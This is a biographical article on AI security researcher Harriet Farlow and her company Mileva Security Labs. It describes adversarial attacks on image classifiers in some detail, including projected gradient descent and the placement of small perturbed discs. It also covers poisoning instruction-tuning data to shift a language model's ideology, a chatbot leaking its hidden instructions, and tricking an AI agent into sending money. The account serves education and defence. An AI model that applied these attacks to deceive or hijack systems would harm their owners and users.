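# Harriet Farlow: from Australian defence data work to founding Mileva Security Labs

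## Education and early career, from physics to the Australian Signals Directorate

Harriet Farlow is an Australian researcher and entrepreneur who works on AI security, which covers how attackers can make AI systems misbehave and what the systems' owners can do about it. She is the chief executive of Mileva Security Labs, which she founded in 2023 to train and advise organisations on such attacks. She also hosts The AI Security Podcast. No Starch Press published her technical handbook, *Practical AI Security*, in June 2026. Earlier she studied physics, consulted on data projects for the Australian military, ran technology workshops for a New York start-up and worked at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Almost all public information about those years comes from Farlow herself, in interviews and the biographies that accompany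 her talks.

### The terms of her field

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make machine-learning models fail, mislead or leak information, and how to prevent it. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may cause a car's vision model to read it as a speed limit, even though a human driver still sees a stop sign. The model uses the pixels of the camera image to score each kind of sign it knows, then picks the one with the highest score. An attacker who can work out which patches of colour lower the score for "stop" and raise another only has to alter those patches. *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, a 2023 submission to the Australian government by Farlow and Banfield, gives the example of specially made glasses that let the wearer evade a facial recognition system or pass for someone else. It dates the first demonstration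 of images doctored to fool a model to 2014. It also lists extracting sensitive information about the training data and hijacking what the model does as possible aims of an attack.

Farlow uses "AI security" to mean the technical and governance practices that protect AI systems from a deliberate adversary. She and Julie Banfield, then Mileva's chief technology officer, treated it as an extension of cyber security. They wanted to adopt practices from that field, including red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

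AI safety covers harm that AI systems can cause without an attacker. If a car misreads a stop sign because its training photographs included too few signs in the rain, that is a safety failure, whereas misreading the sign because an attacker put stickers on it is a security failure, though the crash may be the same. The 2023 submission attributes safety problems to biased data and poor design. Others also use the term for AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and Farlow's 2026 book, which has a chapter on safety, covers such alignment risks too.

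### Physics, consulting and New York

Farlow earned a Bachelor of Science in physics and bioanthropology, the study of human biology and evolution, at the Australian National University in Canberra. The fullest account of her career is UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, an article based on an interview with her. In it, she recalls choosing the degree out of interest "rather than thinking about employability". According to the article, she joined the consulting firm Deloitte in 2016, after her degree, but it doesn't include her graduation year.

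At Deloitte she worked on defence data projects for the Navy and the Air Force. She was a senior consultant, according to *Harriet Farlow*, her speaker profile on Sessionize. She has not said publicly what the projects were, what data they involved or whether they used machine learning, so they are weak evidence of early work on AI. They do show that she worked with military clients from the start of her first job, several years before she joined an intelligence agency.

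Consulting did not suit her for long. She describes a "quarter-life crisis" that took her to Stanford University in 2018 to study astrophysics and data science. It is unclear how long she stayed. Her biographies list a bachelor's degree, a master's in cyber security and the later doctorate, but no Stanford qualification, so she probably took courses there without completing a degree, though she has not said so.

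After Stanford, Farlow spent what UNSW BusinessThink calls a short period in the University of Sydney's physics department, where her job title was data scientist. She then moved to New York as senior delivery lead at a start-up that taught companies about technology (Decoded, according to the author's note in her *Practical AI Security*). She ran training workshops across North America, including Canada and Mexico, to help companies adopt new tools. She told UNSW BusinessThink that she liked the work better than consulting because "it was about teaching them how to solve those problems themselves".

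The Sydney and New York jobs have no published dates, but both must have fallen between her time at Stanford in 2018 and her return to Australia during the COVID-19 pandemic, a period of roughly two years.

### The Australian Signals Directorate

Farlow returned to Australia because of the pandemic, looked for work and joined the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The agency intercepts and analyses electronic communications, finds weaknesses in information systems and builds defences for them. The Minister for Defence is responsible for the agency, according to ASD's *Who we are*.

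Farlow worked in three cyber security teams at the Australian Signals Directorate and eventually became acting technical director of its AI Hub. UNSW BusinessThink reports that in that role she worked with partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, to explore what AI security meant for national security. The names of the three teams and the length of her time as acting director are not public.

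Her dates at ASD are also missing. She joined after the pandemic began, so in 2020 at the earliest. She probably left by 2023, when she founded Mileva, but she has not said when, and she may have stayed at ASD for a while after founding the company. If she did leave by then, she spent about three years or less at the agency, a short time in which to work in three teams and serve as acting technical director.

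The evidence for Farlow's AI Hub role is her own account and profiles that draw on it. Nothing on the record contradicts her, but several of the profiles share whole sentences, so their agreement adds little independent support. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Ethical AI in ASD* mentions work with Five Eyes partners and says the agency uses AI to find valuable intelligence in large volumes of data, automate routine tasks and spot unusual cyber activity early. It does not mention an AI Hub, but an intelligence agency has little reason to publish its internal structure or the names of its middle managers, so the omission would be likely whether or not her account is accurate.

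Descriptions of the role vary in strength, however. Her Sessionize profile lists her as "acting Tech Director" at the "Australian Government", without naming the agency. Speakers Associates' *Harriet Farlow*, a profile by a bureau that sells bookings for her talks, states that she "held operational responsibility for AI security" inside the agency. That is a larger claim than liaising with partners to explore a subject, and the interview-based account does not support it. The title of her 2024 talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, goes further still, listed in Handelman (2025), *DEF CON 32*, as "Hacker Vs. AI Perspectives From An Ex-Spy". She did work for a spy agency, but the teams she describes were cyber security teams, and she has not claimed in her interviews to have collected intelligence on anyone, so "ex-spy" is best taken as a promotional label.

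*Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026), an interview with Farlow, lists "senior roles across the Australian Public Service" in addition to ASD and Deloitte. Her other biographies name no second government employer, and the phrase may just be a loose description of her ASD years.

### A master's degree and an article on encryption law

Farlow completed a master's degree while she was at ASD. Most of her biographies call it a Master of Cyber Security, but *Harriet Farlow*, a page on the site of MINT Research, a group she is affiliated with, calls it a Master of Cyber Security, Strategy and Diplomacy. The longer name is probably the formal one, since people shorten degree titles more often than they lengthen them. That would mean the degree also covered policy and international relations.

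Her first degree has even more names. The UNSW BusinessThink article gives it as physics and bioanthropology, her book as physics and biological anthropology, and Speakers Associates as "Physics and Anthropology". InfoconDB's *Harriet Farlow*, a jokey biography in a database of hacker conferences, gives only "Bachelor in Physics". Bioanthropology and biological anthropology are the same subject. "Anthropology" is broader than what she studied, since it also covers societies and cultures, and "Bachelor in Physics" leaves out half the degree. The shorter versions mostly understate her qualifications, and none of this suggests that she has exaggerated them.

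Her earliest listed academic publication also dates from this period. In 2022 she and Belinda Edwards published "Shining a Light on Encryption Laws" in *Computer Law & Security Review*. Encryption laws commonly deal with how far police and intelligence agencies can oblige companies to help them access encrypted content. The topic was relevant to the work of a signals intelligence agency, and the rough dates suggest Farlow was still employed at one when the article came out. Her doctoral supervisor, Timothy Lynar, includes the article among six works by Farlow on his web page, tlynar's *Current research students*. The other five all concern machine learning and have Lynar as a co-author. The encryption article belongs with her policy work, as does her submission to government a year later.

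### Was she a defence data scientist?

Before founding Mileva, Farlow was a consultant on defence data projects and later worked at ASD. That description is more accurate than "defence data scientist", which does not match any job she is known to have held. At Deloitte, a private firm, she was a senior consultant on defence work that involved data. At Sydney, she was a data scientist in the university's physics department. ASD belongs to the Defence portfolio, and her Sessionize profile describes her government work as combining data science, cyber security and national security, but the only title she has made public from those years is acting technical director.

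Farlow uses "data science" broadly. She told Croft (2024), who interviewed her for a Canberra innovation network, that she had worked in data science for six years before she came across AI security in 2021. Counting from Deloitte in 2016 gives about five years, so she either rounded up or included earlier work that her biographies leave out. She must also have counted the consulting and the New York workshops, since her only job with "data scientist" in its title was short.

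The statement in her book's author note that she has spent ten years "working at the intersection of AI and security" is a bigger stretch. Ten years before 2026 is 2016, when she started at Deloitte. But according to her own speaker profile, she first encountered AI security and adversarial machine learning in 2021, when she began a doctorate at UNSW Canberra. She spent the first half of the decade on data work and technology teaching, some of it for military clients. That gave her a background in data and a feel for how large organisations take up new technology, both of which matter in her present job, but she has worked on attacks against AI for only about five of the ten years.

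### The gap she saw in 2022

Farlow says that once she was working at ASD and had started the doctorate, she found that people inside and outside national security saw the risk of attacks on AI systems very differently. People in national security took it seriously and planned on the basis that an opponent would try to turn a system against its owner. "Exploitation is assumed, not dismissed", she told Pandagle. Most of the private organisations she talked to at conferences in 2022 had never heard of AI security, though she thought they were the most likely targets. The people who built the models were often no better informed, and she told Croft she "couldn't believe" that most of them had never learned about the risk.

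The national security part of this is hard to check. Farlow has said that when she began warning companies, the only evidence she had for her case was classified. ASD's public statement on AI offers a little support. One of its principles is that AI should stay "protected from external interference", so the agency was at least aware of the problem. But the statement is undated, and it doesn't show that ASD put the principle into practice.

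The other half of the claim rests on her memory of conversations, with no record of how many companies she spoke to or which ones. Still, people who attend cyber security conferences ought to know more about a new kind of attack than the average business does, so if they had not heard of it, awareness elsewhere was probably lower. Her 2023 submission with Banfield also supports the claim. Citing an industry study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, they wrote that over 90 per cent of surveyed business leaders reported using some kind of AI, while "just a fraction" of those businesses considered AI security or knew of it. They did not give a figure for the fraction. This evidence makes it believable that awareness was low, but does not show how low.

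Farlow remembers often being the only person to give a talk devoted to AI security at mainstream cyber security conferences in 2021, apparently the same year she first came across the subject. She told Pandagle that it felt like "shouting into a void".

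## Doctoral research on attacks against machine-learning models

Farlow began her doctorate in 2021 at UNSW Canberra, a campus of the University of New South Wales. She wrote her five papers on machine learning with three academics there. Matthew Garratt and her supervisor, Timothy Lynar, work in engineering and information technology, and Gavin Mount works in the humanities and social sciences. The first paper, from 2023, presents attacks on image classifiers. The later ones cover ways to classify attacks, ideology in language models, and organisations' readiness for AI security rules.

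While still a doctoral candidate, Farlow listed her interests in an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. They were adversarial machine learning, evading and optimising models, game theory, cyber security, and bias and fairness.

### Has she finished the doctorate?

It is unclear whether Farlow has finished her PhD. UNSW BusinessThink, writing about two and a half years after she founded Mileva in 2023, said she was still completing it. Lynar's student page, which mentions a 2025 conference, lists her as a current student. The organisers of Black Hat MEA, a security conference where she spoke about the likelihood of AI security incidents, call her a "PhD researcher", which could describe a student or a graduate.

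The 2026 biographies suggest that Farlow has her PhD, but none states that the university awarded it. Speakers Associates, in a profile written after her book came out in June, lists "PhD in machine learning security, UNSW Canberra" with her master's and bachelor's degrees. The publisher's biography says only that "Farlow's PhD is in adversarial machine learning". The author's note in her book also says that her PhD "is in" the subject, but that she "holds" a master's and a bachelor's. That wording would also fit someone who had not yet submitted a thesis or was waiting for the examiners.

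None of these biographies gives a thesis title or completion date, or calls her Dr Farlow. She had probably not finished in late 2025, and by mid-2026 she either had finished or was close to finishing. A thesis in the university's repository would confirm that she had finished, though universities sometimes delay releasing theses.

### Distributed Adversarial Regions

Many attacks on image classifiers change every pixel slightly or put a conspicuous patch on or near the object. Both are awkward in the physical world, since an attacker can't repaint a whole street and may not want to touch the object. In *The Race to Robustness*, Farlow, Garratt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few small altered areas in the picture, which they called Distributed Adversarial Regions (DARs), would be enough to fool a classifier. They intended DARs for urban camouflage, which means hiding soldiers, equipment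 or civilians who want privacy from cameras in built-up areas.

The method begins with a search for the spots in an image where a change would most reduce the classifier's confidence in its answer. The researchers placed a small disc at the best one, two, three or four spots. They filled each disc using projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of finding damaging changes to an image, along with smoothing and colour filters. PGD repeats one step many times:

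x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + ε · sign(∇J(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is the correct label and θ is the model. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less weight. The gradient, ∇J, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Each pixel then moves a small distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, and Π pulls the result back if it is too far from the original. In a DAR, only the pixels inside the discs change.

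Farlow and colleagues took pictures of cars, tanks, ships and animals from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and made over 500 altered versions by adding patterned discs 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 pixels across. They calculated the patterns using one classifier, MobileNetV2, so their test on that model was a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. They then tested the same pictures on NasNetMobile and DenseNet169 as a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no such knowledge.

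Confidence fell by 40.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 23.8%, so the effect depended heavily on the picture. If the drops roughly follow a bell curve, about a third were smaller than 17% or larger than 64%. Filling the discs with random noise cut confidence by 21.1%, about half as much. The models therefore look fragile, but much of the drop did not depend on carefully calculated patterns.

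Altering the whole image still worked better, by 18.1% on average, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers limited the whole-image attack to changes of at most 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. They set no such limit for the discs, which did not have to be invisible to people.

### Checking the claims against the figures

The researchers concluded that confidence falls as the discs grow in size and number. The table gives their figures for the average loss of confidence across the three models, in percentage points, and means calculated from those figures.

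| Disc diameter (pixels) | 1 disc | 2 discs | 3 discs | 4 discs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.8 | 19.5 | 27.6 | 36.3 | 25.8 |
| 6 | 26.8 | 23.5 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 34.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 41.1 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 44.3 |
| 14 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 54.0 |
| 18 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Mean | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 43.9 |

The claim about size holds, since the average loss more than doubled between the smallest discs and the largest. The claim about number mostly fails, because going from one disc to four added only about two points on average, and at 14 pixels four discs caused much less loss than one. Adding discs clearly increased the loss only when the discs were very small.

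Some of the unevenness may come from a small sample. There are 20 combinations of disc size and number, so if every photograph was altered in all 20 ways, 500 altered versions would need only about 25 originals. NasNetMobile's results are especially erratic. With 14-pixel discs, its average confidence was zero with two discs and 40.5% with four, and it is hard to see why adding two discs would raise it.

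A more serious problem is that the figures for each model conflict with Farlow and colleagues' claim that larger models were more robust. DenseNet169, the largest of the three, shows the biggest reduction at 50.0%, compared with 46.1% for MobileNetV2 and 25.0% for NasNetMobile. These reductions average out at the headline 40.4%.

These figures are probably the confidence left after the attack, mislabelled as the confidence lost. In the detailed results, the remaining confidence averages 46.1% for MobileNetV2, exactly the reported "reduction". It averages 28.6% for NasNetMobile and 53.8% for DenseNet169, both within four points of the reported figures. If DenseNet169 had lost 50 points and kept 53.8, it would have started above 100%, which is impossible. The figures could be true reductions if they came from a different set of pictures or disc settings, but the exact match for MobileNetV2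 makes that less likely.

On this reading, DenseNet169 did hold up best. But NasNetMobile, which the paper counts as the middle model by size, did worse than the smallest, so the results show no consistent link between size and robustness. Three models of different designs could not establish one anyway. The headline result still holds, largely by coincidence, because the models began at about 87% confidence on average and lost nearly as much as they kept.

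The attack also worked on the two models it was not designed to fool. With the largest discs, confidence averaged under 7% for NasNetMobile and 27% for DenseNet169, against 45% for MobileNetV2, the intended target. This is odd, because knowledge of a model should help the attacker. Perhaps large coloured discs confuse a classifier whatever their pattern, as the result for random noise also suggests.

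### Lower confidence and wrong labels

A classifier outputs whichever label scores highest, so a drop in confidence does not by itself make its answer wrong. If "ship" falls from 90% to 50% and the next label, "dock", has 20%, the answer is still "ship". A wrong label is a much more serious failure than lower confidence in the right one. In a famous earlier attack, which the paper describes, a classifier labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

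Farlow and her co-authors did not report how often the label changed. It must have changed in a few settings, because NasNetMobile's average confidence in the original label twice rounded to zero. The usual ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, so its top choice always has at least 0.1% confidence, and the original label must have stopped being the top choice for most of those pictures. Most of the results left a good deal of confidence in the original label, and they don't show whether the label changed.

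The paper also refers to object detection, but these three models are classifiers, which label a whole picture. A security camera would normally need a detector, which finds each object and marks where it is. The experiment does not show that DARs can hide anything from a detector.

The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, but still a useful one. Small changes to a digital image can greatly reduce a classifier's confidence, and some of the sensitive spots lie away from the object. In pictures of ships, for instance, the churned water around the hull had a strong effect, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognise ships partly by the sea. The authors proposed using DARs to find such dependence during testing, which seems a better use for them than camouflage. They had not yet made physical versions or tried different distances and angles.

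All three classifiers date from before 2019, so these results are now mainly of historical interest and provide little evidence of how current vision models would perform under attack. According to work from 2025 and 2026, vision models are still open to attack and no single defence protects every part of an AI system, though attacks that succeed in academic tests may fail in real conditions. Military interest has also continued. A writer in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, warns that such attacks "can blind or mislead enemy forces".

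Farlow's position has become more cautious. In a 2023 paper, she and her colleagues called DARs "highly generalisable" to black-box settings and wrote that an attacker with very little skill could use the method. In *AI Threats*, a chapter of her 2026 book from No Starch Press, she writes that attacks on AI often depend on context, vary widely in effect between models, and take specific technical knowledge and considerable computing power. She describes documented real-world attacks as fairly rare. One of her examples is from 2020, when attackers got past AI-powered cameras meant to stop poaching in a South African park, and four rhinos died. Her later view fits the erratic results of the 2023 paper better than the paper's own conclusions did.

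### Disrupt, deceive, disclose

The 2023 paper described the aims of an attack with four verbs: evade, deceive, hijack and leak. A year later, Farlow, Tania Sadhani and the three Canberra academics presented a simpler scheme at ICITA, an information technology conference. They called it the 3D model. Farlow sets it out again in her book, where she defines three kinds of attack by what the attacker wants:

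- **Disrupt:** make an AI system fail or stop working as intended. Microsoft's own red team did this when it combined ordinary hacking with adversarial machine learning to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform.
- **Deceive:** make the system reach a particular wrong decision that the attacker has planned. In 2023 a Vice journalist used an AI-generated copy of his voice to pass Lloyds Bank's voice check and get into his own account.
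- **Disclose:** make the system leak sensitive information about the model, its training data or what users have typed. A chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions to a user is a simple case.

All three examples are in the No Starch Press chapter, though Farlow does not assign them to the categories there. She matches the three D's, which describe what an attacker does, to the standard triad of properties that cyber security defenders protect: disruption threatens availability, deception threatens integrity and disclosure threatens confidentiality.

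The scheme is easy to remember and helps managers who know the triad start learning the subject, but it matches the triad only loosely. A DAR that makes a classifier miss a ship, without making it choose any particular wrong label, is disruption by Farlow's definition. Yet the classifier is still available to its users and is giving them wrong answers, which a security professional would normally call a loss of integrity rather than availability. The difference between disruption and deception therefore depends on whether the attacker planned a specific error, and a defender who sees a wrong answer may have no way to know that.

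Hijacking, the fourth aim from 2023, has no category of its own. Tricking an AI agent into sending money to a thief would presumably count as deception, though the harm comes from what the agent does afterwards. The missing category matters more now that companies give AI systems tools and permissions. Farlow's book uses more detailed frameworks for such systems.

### Ideology in language models and the compliance survey

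Farlow and the same three co-authors also presented two conference papers on language models in 2024, "Memes in the Machine" and "Beyond Words". Both concern ideology, and "Beyond Words" names memetic theory as its approach. In memetic theory, ideas spread by being copied, somewhat as genes do. Language models are a natural subject for this theory because they learn from text people have written and produce more text for others to read.

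A model's views are a security concern because somebody could deliberately push them in a chosen direction. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* by adding ideologically slanted examples to the data used to train models to follow instructions. A small number of examples changed a model's ideology significantly, and the change spread from one topic to others. An attacker who could slip text into a company's training data might therefore influence answers on subjects the text never mentioned.

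Measuring a model's ideology is difficult because a model that declines to answer a political question can look neutral. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, by Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, uses a 105-item test that separates refusing to answer from taking a side. Any claim that a model has a political leaning depends on making that distinction properly.

The fifth paper is a survey of whether organisations in several sectors are ready to comply with AI security requirements. Lynar's page lists it as submitted to a 2025 conference, not as published. Its results could test Farlow's long-standing claim that organisations know too little about AI security. Her company sells help with that problem, so the selection of organisations and the wording of the questions deserve close scrutiny.

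### Conference talks and the casino

Farlow's earliest talk on record is from 2023, two years after the ones she described to Pandagle. *How to Hack an AI* (Farlow, 2023) introduced adversarial machine learning to the audience at a SANS Institute summit on AI and cyber security. She was chief executive of Mileva by then.

She used the same title for a talk at an undated Sydney meeting of SecTalks, a security group. In her plan for the talk, *How to Hack an AI*, Farlow promised demonstrations of glasses that fool facial recognition, stickers that disguise objects, and noise in which speech software detects words that people cannot hear. She also promised some of her own research.

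Small conferences leave few records online, so the lack of an earlier one does not prove her wrong. But she was new to the subject in 2021, so she would have had to become a regular speaker on it within months. She may be dating the start of her speaking career a year or so too early.

Her best-known talks came in August 2024, when she presented at two hacker conferences in Las Vegas within four days. Both borrowed the casino heist from the *Ocean's* films. The first, at BSides Las Vegas, was *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (or Girl)* (2024). She joked in the abstract that her local intelligence agencies wouldn't let her play with their biometric systems. Canberra's casino had agreed to cooperate instead, and she had also used some of her own equipment. She planned to demonstrate attacks on facial recognition, retina scanning and voice recognition, and to discuss defences and whether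 such a heist was feasible.

In her abstract for the second talk, DEF CON's *On Your Ocean's 11 Team, I'm the AI Guy (technically Girl)* (2024), she made the firmer claim that she had bypassed the casino's facial recognition, surveillance and gameplay monitoring. She added that only a couple of companies in the world supply this kind of software. If so, a weakness found in one small casino might exist in many larger ones, though the uneven DAR results are a reason not to assume an attack will transfer.

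The two abstracts describe different targets. Retina scanners and voice recognition appear only in the first, where Farlow mentions her own equipment, and neither abstract places them at the casino. The newsletter tl;dr sec combined the two when it reported that she "tested casino biometrics", including retina scanners.

The casino's cooperation makes this red teaming rather than a break-in, and makes the account more believable, since the casino could have contradicted her. However, the abstracts omit her success rate, the number of attempts, and whether she attacked live systems or copies. They support the claim that she got past some of the casino's AI systems at least once, but not that she could do so reliably or could have robbed the casino.

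She gave another talk at DEF CON that year, billed as the view of an "ex-spy". According to Speakers Associates, it was about how popular culture shapes what people expect of AI in national security.

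## Mileva Security Labs and her current roles

Farlow founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023 and named it after Mileva Marić, a mathematician and physicist who was Albert Einstein's first wife. The Canberra Innovation Network, which helps local start-ups, supported the launch. Mileva sells training, advice and security assessments to organisations that use AI. By late 2025 it had run so short of money that Farlow had let most of the staff go and thought about quitting.

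### Staff and services

Julie Banfield was chief technology officer in 2023, when she and Farlow wrote their submission to the government. How long she stayed is not public. Farlow had just hired a full-time researcher when she spoke to Croft in July 2024. This was probably Tania Sadhani, a data scientist who joined as a researcher and was co-hosting the company's podcast within months. In *Episode 7* of the podcast, Farlow and Sadhani introduced another colleague, Miranda R., who had started out as a cyber security analyst. According to Farlow and Sadhani, by April 2025 she was Mileva's "threat intel lead" and the company was sending out a fortnightly newsletter on new threats. In *AI Vulnerability Research with Aditya Rana*, Farlow interviewed a fourth employee, who looked for security flaws in AI systems.

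Mileva has not published its headcount. In mid-2024 everyone on the team was a woman, and in March 2026 Farlow said women had always made up more than 80% of it. She says this is partly because of her own "subconscious biases" in hiring and partly because most of the people who contact her about work are women.

Mileva's executive training uses realistic attack scenarios because Farlow wants to sharpen executives' judgement, not turn them into engineers. She told Pandagle that Mileva judges the results by changes in behaviour rather than by quizzes. That is a sensible standard, since an employee can pass a quiz on confidential data and still paste a client's file into a chatbot. It is also harder to meet, because someone has to record how people behaved before and after the training. Mileva has not published any such results.

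The company first assesses how mature a client's AI security is, then adds controls gradually. Farlow usually advises clients to assess the risk of every tool, including office software that has AI features switched on by default. She also tells them to record where their data goes and to make a named person responsible for AI security.

The assessments are the least publicly visible part of the business. Farlow's publisher says she has led them for Fortune 500 companies and government agencies "worldwide", but no client has published one. Speakers Associates mentions "work with organisations including HSBC, Mastercard, and Lenovo" in a passage about her ability to address different audiences, so it may mean talks rather than assessments.

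Mileva also tried to move into products. Farlow told Croft in July 2024 that the team had "just started building our first tech product", without saying what it was. Later that year, in *Episode 11*, she and Sadhani discussed the trade-offs of starting a business, including whether to sell services or products. Her interviews from late 2025 and 2026 cover only consulting and training. The company most likely dropped the product or never finished it, though Farlow has not said so publicly.

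### Why the business struggled

Mileva's customers did not know they had a problem, and Farlow told UNSW BusinessThink that the only evidence she had to persuade them was classified. That is an overstatement, since her 2023 submission relied on public demonstrations. She presumably could not show customers evidence that foreign governments or criminals were attacking systems like theirs, which a sceptical buyer would most want to see.

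Many of those who did understand the risk thought someone else was responsible for it. Farlow says potential clients often reply that Microsoft is responsible for their security because they use Microsoft. A supplier can protect its own model and servers, but the customer still decides which files an AI assistant may open and what staff may type into it.

Large organisations that wanted Mileva's services still took a long time over procurement, and under at least one major contract they paid only after Mileva had delivered all the work. As a result, Mileva nearly went broke while doing profitable work. A hypothetical small firm with a nine-month, $300,000 job that spends $25,000 a month on staff will make a profit of $75,000, but it has to find $225,000 before the customer pays anything. A big consultancy can cover that gap with income from other clients, but a new company with one large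 customer may not be able to.

### Grants, investment and the house

By July 2024 the company had won over $100,000 in grants, roughly enough to employ one researcher for a year. It also went through UNSW's 10x accelerator for start-ups.

Farlow has given two detailed accounts of the crisis that followed, one to UNSW BusinessThink in late 2025 and one to Pandagle in March 2026. In both, customers paid too late and she made up the shortfall herself. In the first, she went without pay so that her staff could be paid, could not "afford to live anywhere", and eventually had to let most of the team go anyway. In the second, she sold her house to keep the company going and pay her team. The March interview doesn't mention anyone losing a job, so someone who read only that account could easily conclude that the sale had saved the team.

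UNSW BusinessThink presents a contract Mileva won from the Australian Bureau of Statistics in 2025 as a sign that businesses were finally paying attention. Farlow told Pandagle that she had to sell her house because of the same contract, since the money came only at the end. Both accounts can be true if the company was already short of cash when it won the contract, and the contract made the shortage worse until the Bureau paid. It is also unclear whether the job losses came before or after the house sale.

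The two interviews also describe Mileva's funding differently, but their accounts are compatible. UNSW BusinessThink writes that Mileva had secured "investment", while Farlow told Pandagle that it is "not VC-backed", meaning that no venture capital fund owns part of it. "Investment" is the interviewer's word and could cover grants, a private backer or money from the accelerator, since accelerators often buy a small stake in the companies they take on. Mileva has not named an investor or an amount.

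Her reasons for doing without venture capital are less clear. In March 2026 she said she chose this to avoid pressure to put short-term profit ahead of security. A few months earlier she had listed "trying to bootstrap the whole thing", or growing without outside investors, among the reasons the company "just wasn't working". She may well have held the principle from the start and still had difficulties because of it. She has not said whether any fund made her an offer, so it's hard to know how much choice she had.

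The earlier account deserves more weight on the job losses because it includes facts that a founder has little reason to invent. However, it appeared in BusinessThink, a sympathetic outlet because its publisher, UNSW, runs the accelerator and is where Farlow was studying.

### The Bureau of Statistics contract

Mileva and another firm, Malware Security, jointly won a tender to do AI security work for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, according to *How this Canberra female-led firm beat big consulting*, an undated profile in the local magazine HerCanberra. The bureau runs the national census and holds confidential data about almost everyone in the country. The two firms were to write an AI security framework and guidance on assessing risk. In interviews, Farlow also mentions mandatory training for staff.

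HerCanberra's description of this as a small company beating the large consultancies fits Mileva, but Mileva's partner, Malware Security, was an established government supplier. Stoago's *What does MALWARE SECURITY PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a summary of public contract data, lists 64 contracts worth $34.2 million for Malware Security since 2018. About 84% of that money came from the Australian Signals Directorate, where Farlow used to work. The two firms were also close. HerCanberra names Malware Security's manager as Miranda R., almost certainly the same person who had led threat intelligence at Mileva.

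No public contract notice clearly matches the job. Malware Security has had four contracts with the Bureau, worth $1.3 million in total, but Stoago's summary doesn't identify any of them as AI work or mention Mileva. If one of the four is the AI contract, Mileva was probably a subcontractor, which would explain why its name is missing. The job would then have been worth $1.3 million at most, and Mileva would have received only part of that.

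The Bureau's publications offer some indirect support. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI transparency statement* (2026), published in July, does not mention Mileva, but it requires all staff who use AI to complete AI training and follow directives on acceptable use. The July 2025 version had no such rule. It said only that the Bureau had "provided AI fundamentals training to staff", according to ANU Cybernetics' *Australian Bureau of Statistics*, a page that tracks changes to the statement. The new rule appeared at about the time one would expect if Mileva had delivered a mandatory course.

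"AI training" is a broader term than AI security training, and the Bureau may instead have been responding to the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which oversees federal technology policy and updated its policy on responsible AI use for all agencies that December. Farlow's account is still believable, because she has named the client in public and the Bureau could easily have objected.

### How many firsts?

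Farlow and those who promote her work describe the Bureau contract as a first, but they disagree about what kind:

- UNSW BusinessThink quotes her calling it the first AI security policy for a government department outside national security.
- HerCanberra calls it "Australia's very first dedicated AI security contract", with no exception for national security.
- Speakers Associates credits her with the first mandatory AI security training programme in any Australian organisation, which would have to include every bank and intelligence agency.

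The narrowest claim is plausible, and it matters little that the Bureau is an agency rather than a department. In July 2025 the Bureau already had general rules for using AI, as did other agencies under the government-wide policy. A document devoted to deliberate attacks on AI would have been different, and perhaps no other civilian agency had one.

The broader claims are nearly impossible to check. Contracts with the Australian Signals Directorate often carry labels such as "Professional Services", and any of them could have involved AI security years earlier. Companies also rarely publish their staff training requirements. Outsiders can say only that nobody has publicly produced an earlier example.

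Her publisher's description of Mileva as "Australia's first dedicated AI security company" has the same weakness. The word "dedicated" excludes general cyber security firms that also test AI, such as Malware Security, which has a $65,000 contract with the Department of Finance to look for vulnerabilities in GovAI Chat, a government chatbot. Mileva may have been the first Australian company to work only on AI security, but the claim comes from her own publisher and no independent body has tested it.

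### Her current roles

Farlow was still Mileva's chief executive in mid-2026, according to her most recent profile, by Speakers Associates. No other source reports that the company "now operates from Australia and London". Mileva has not published details of a London office, staff or clients, and the phrase could mean as little as one person working there.

She hosts The AI Security Podcast with Sadhani and publishes it under the name HarrietHacks, which she also uses for her YouTube channel and speaking website. The show began on 25 July 2024 and had 54 episodes by 27 May 2026, according to Pod Engine's *The AI Security Podcast*. Its audience is small. Pod Engine counted 14,890 YouTube views by September 2025 and one rating on Apple Podcasts in the United States. Guests have included Shain Singh, who co-leads a list of the top ten security risks in machine learning for OWASP, a non-profit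 that publishes such lists for software developers.

The podcast can be careful with evidence. An episode in May 2026 covered Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Mozilla had used it to find 271 vulnerabilities in a version of Firefox before release, and the episode treated this as some of the most concrete evidence of what Mythos could do. But it explained that people could have found the same flaws more slowly, and that a widely quoted figure of thousands of vulnerabilities rested on about 200 findings that experts had checked by hand.

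Her course, AI Security Fundamentals, lasts eight weeks and combines self-paced material with live seminars. She also gives paid talks, including "AI Is Now an Attack Surface", for leaders about to deploy AI, and "The Last Firewall", about human judgement and control as AI systems become more capable. In mid-2026 her agency was taking bookings for 2027 and a few remaining dates in 2026.

MINT Research (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory), a group that studies the ethics and politics of AI, lists her as a research affiliate. Its page about her is undated and describes her as a PhD candidate, so this affiliation is less certain to be current than her other roles.

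In December 2024 Farlow was a finalist for a Vogue Codes Future Innovator award, and Vogue Australia profiled her. Earlier that year Microsoft interviewed her for a series. Croft's article calls her "one of the 14 AI security experts worldwide", which must mean that the series had 14 interviewees, since the field had far more than 14 experts.

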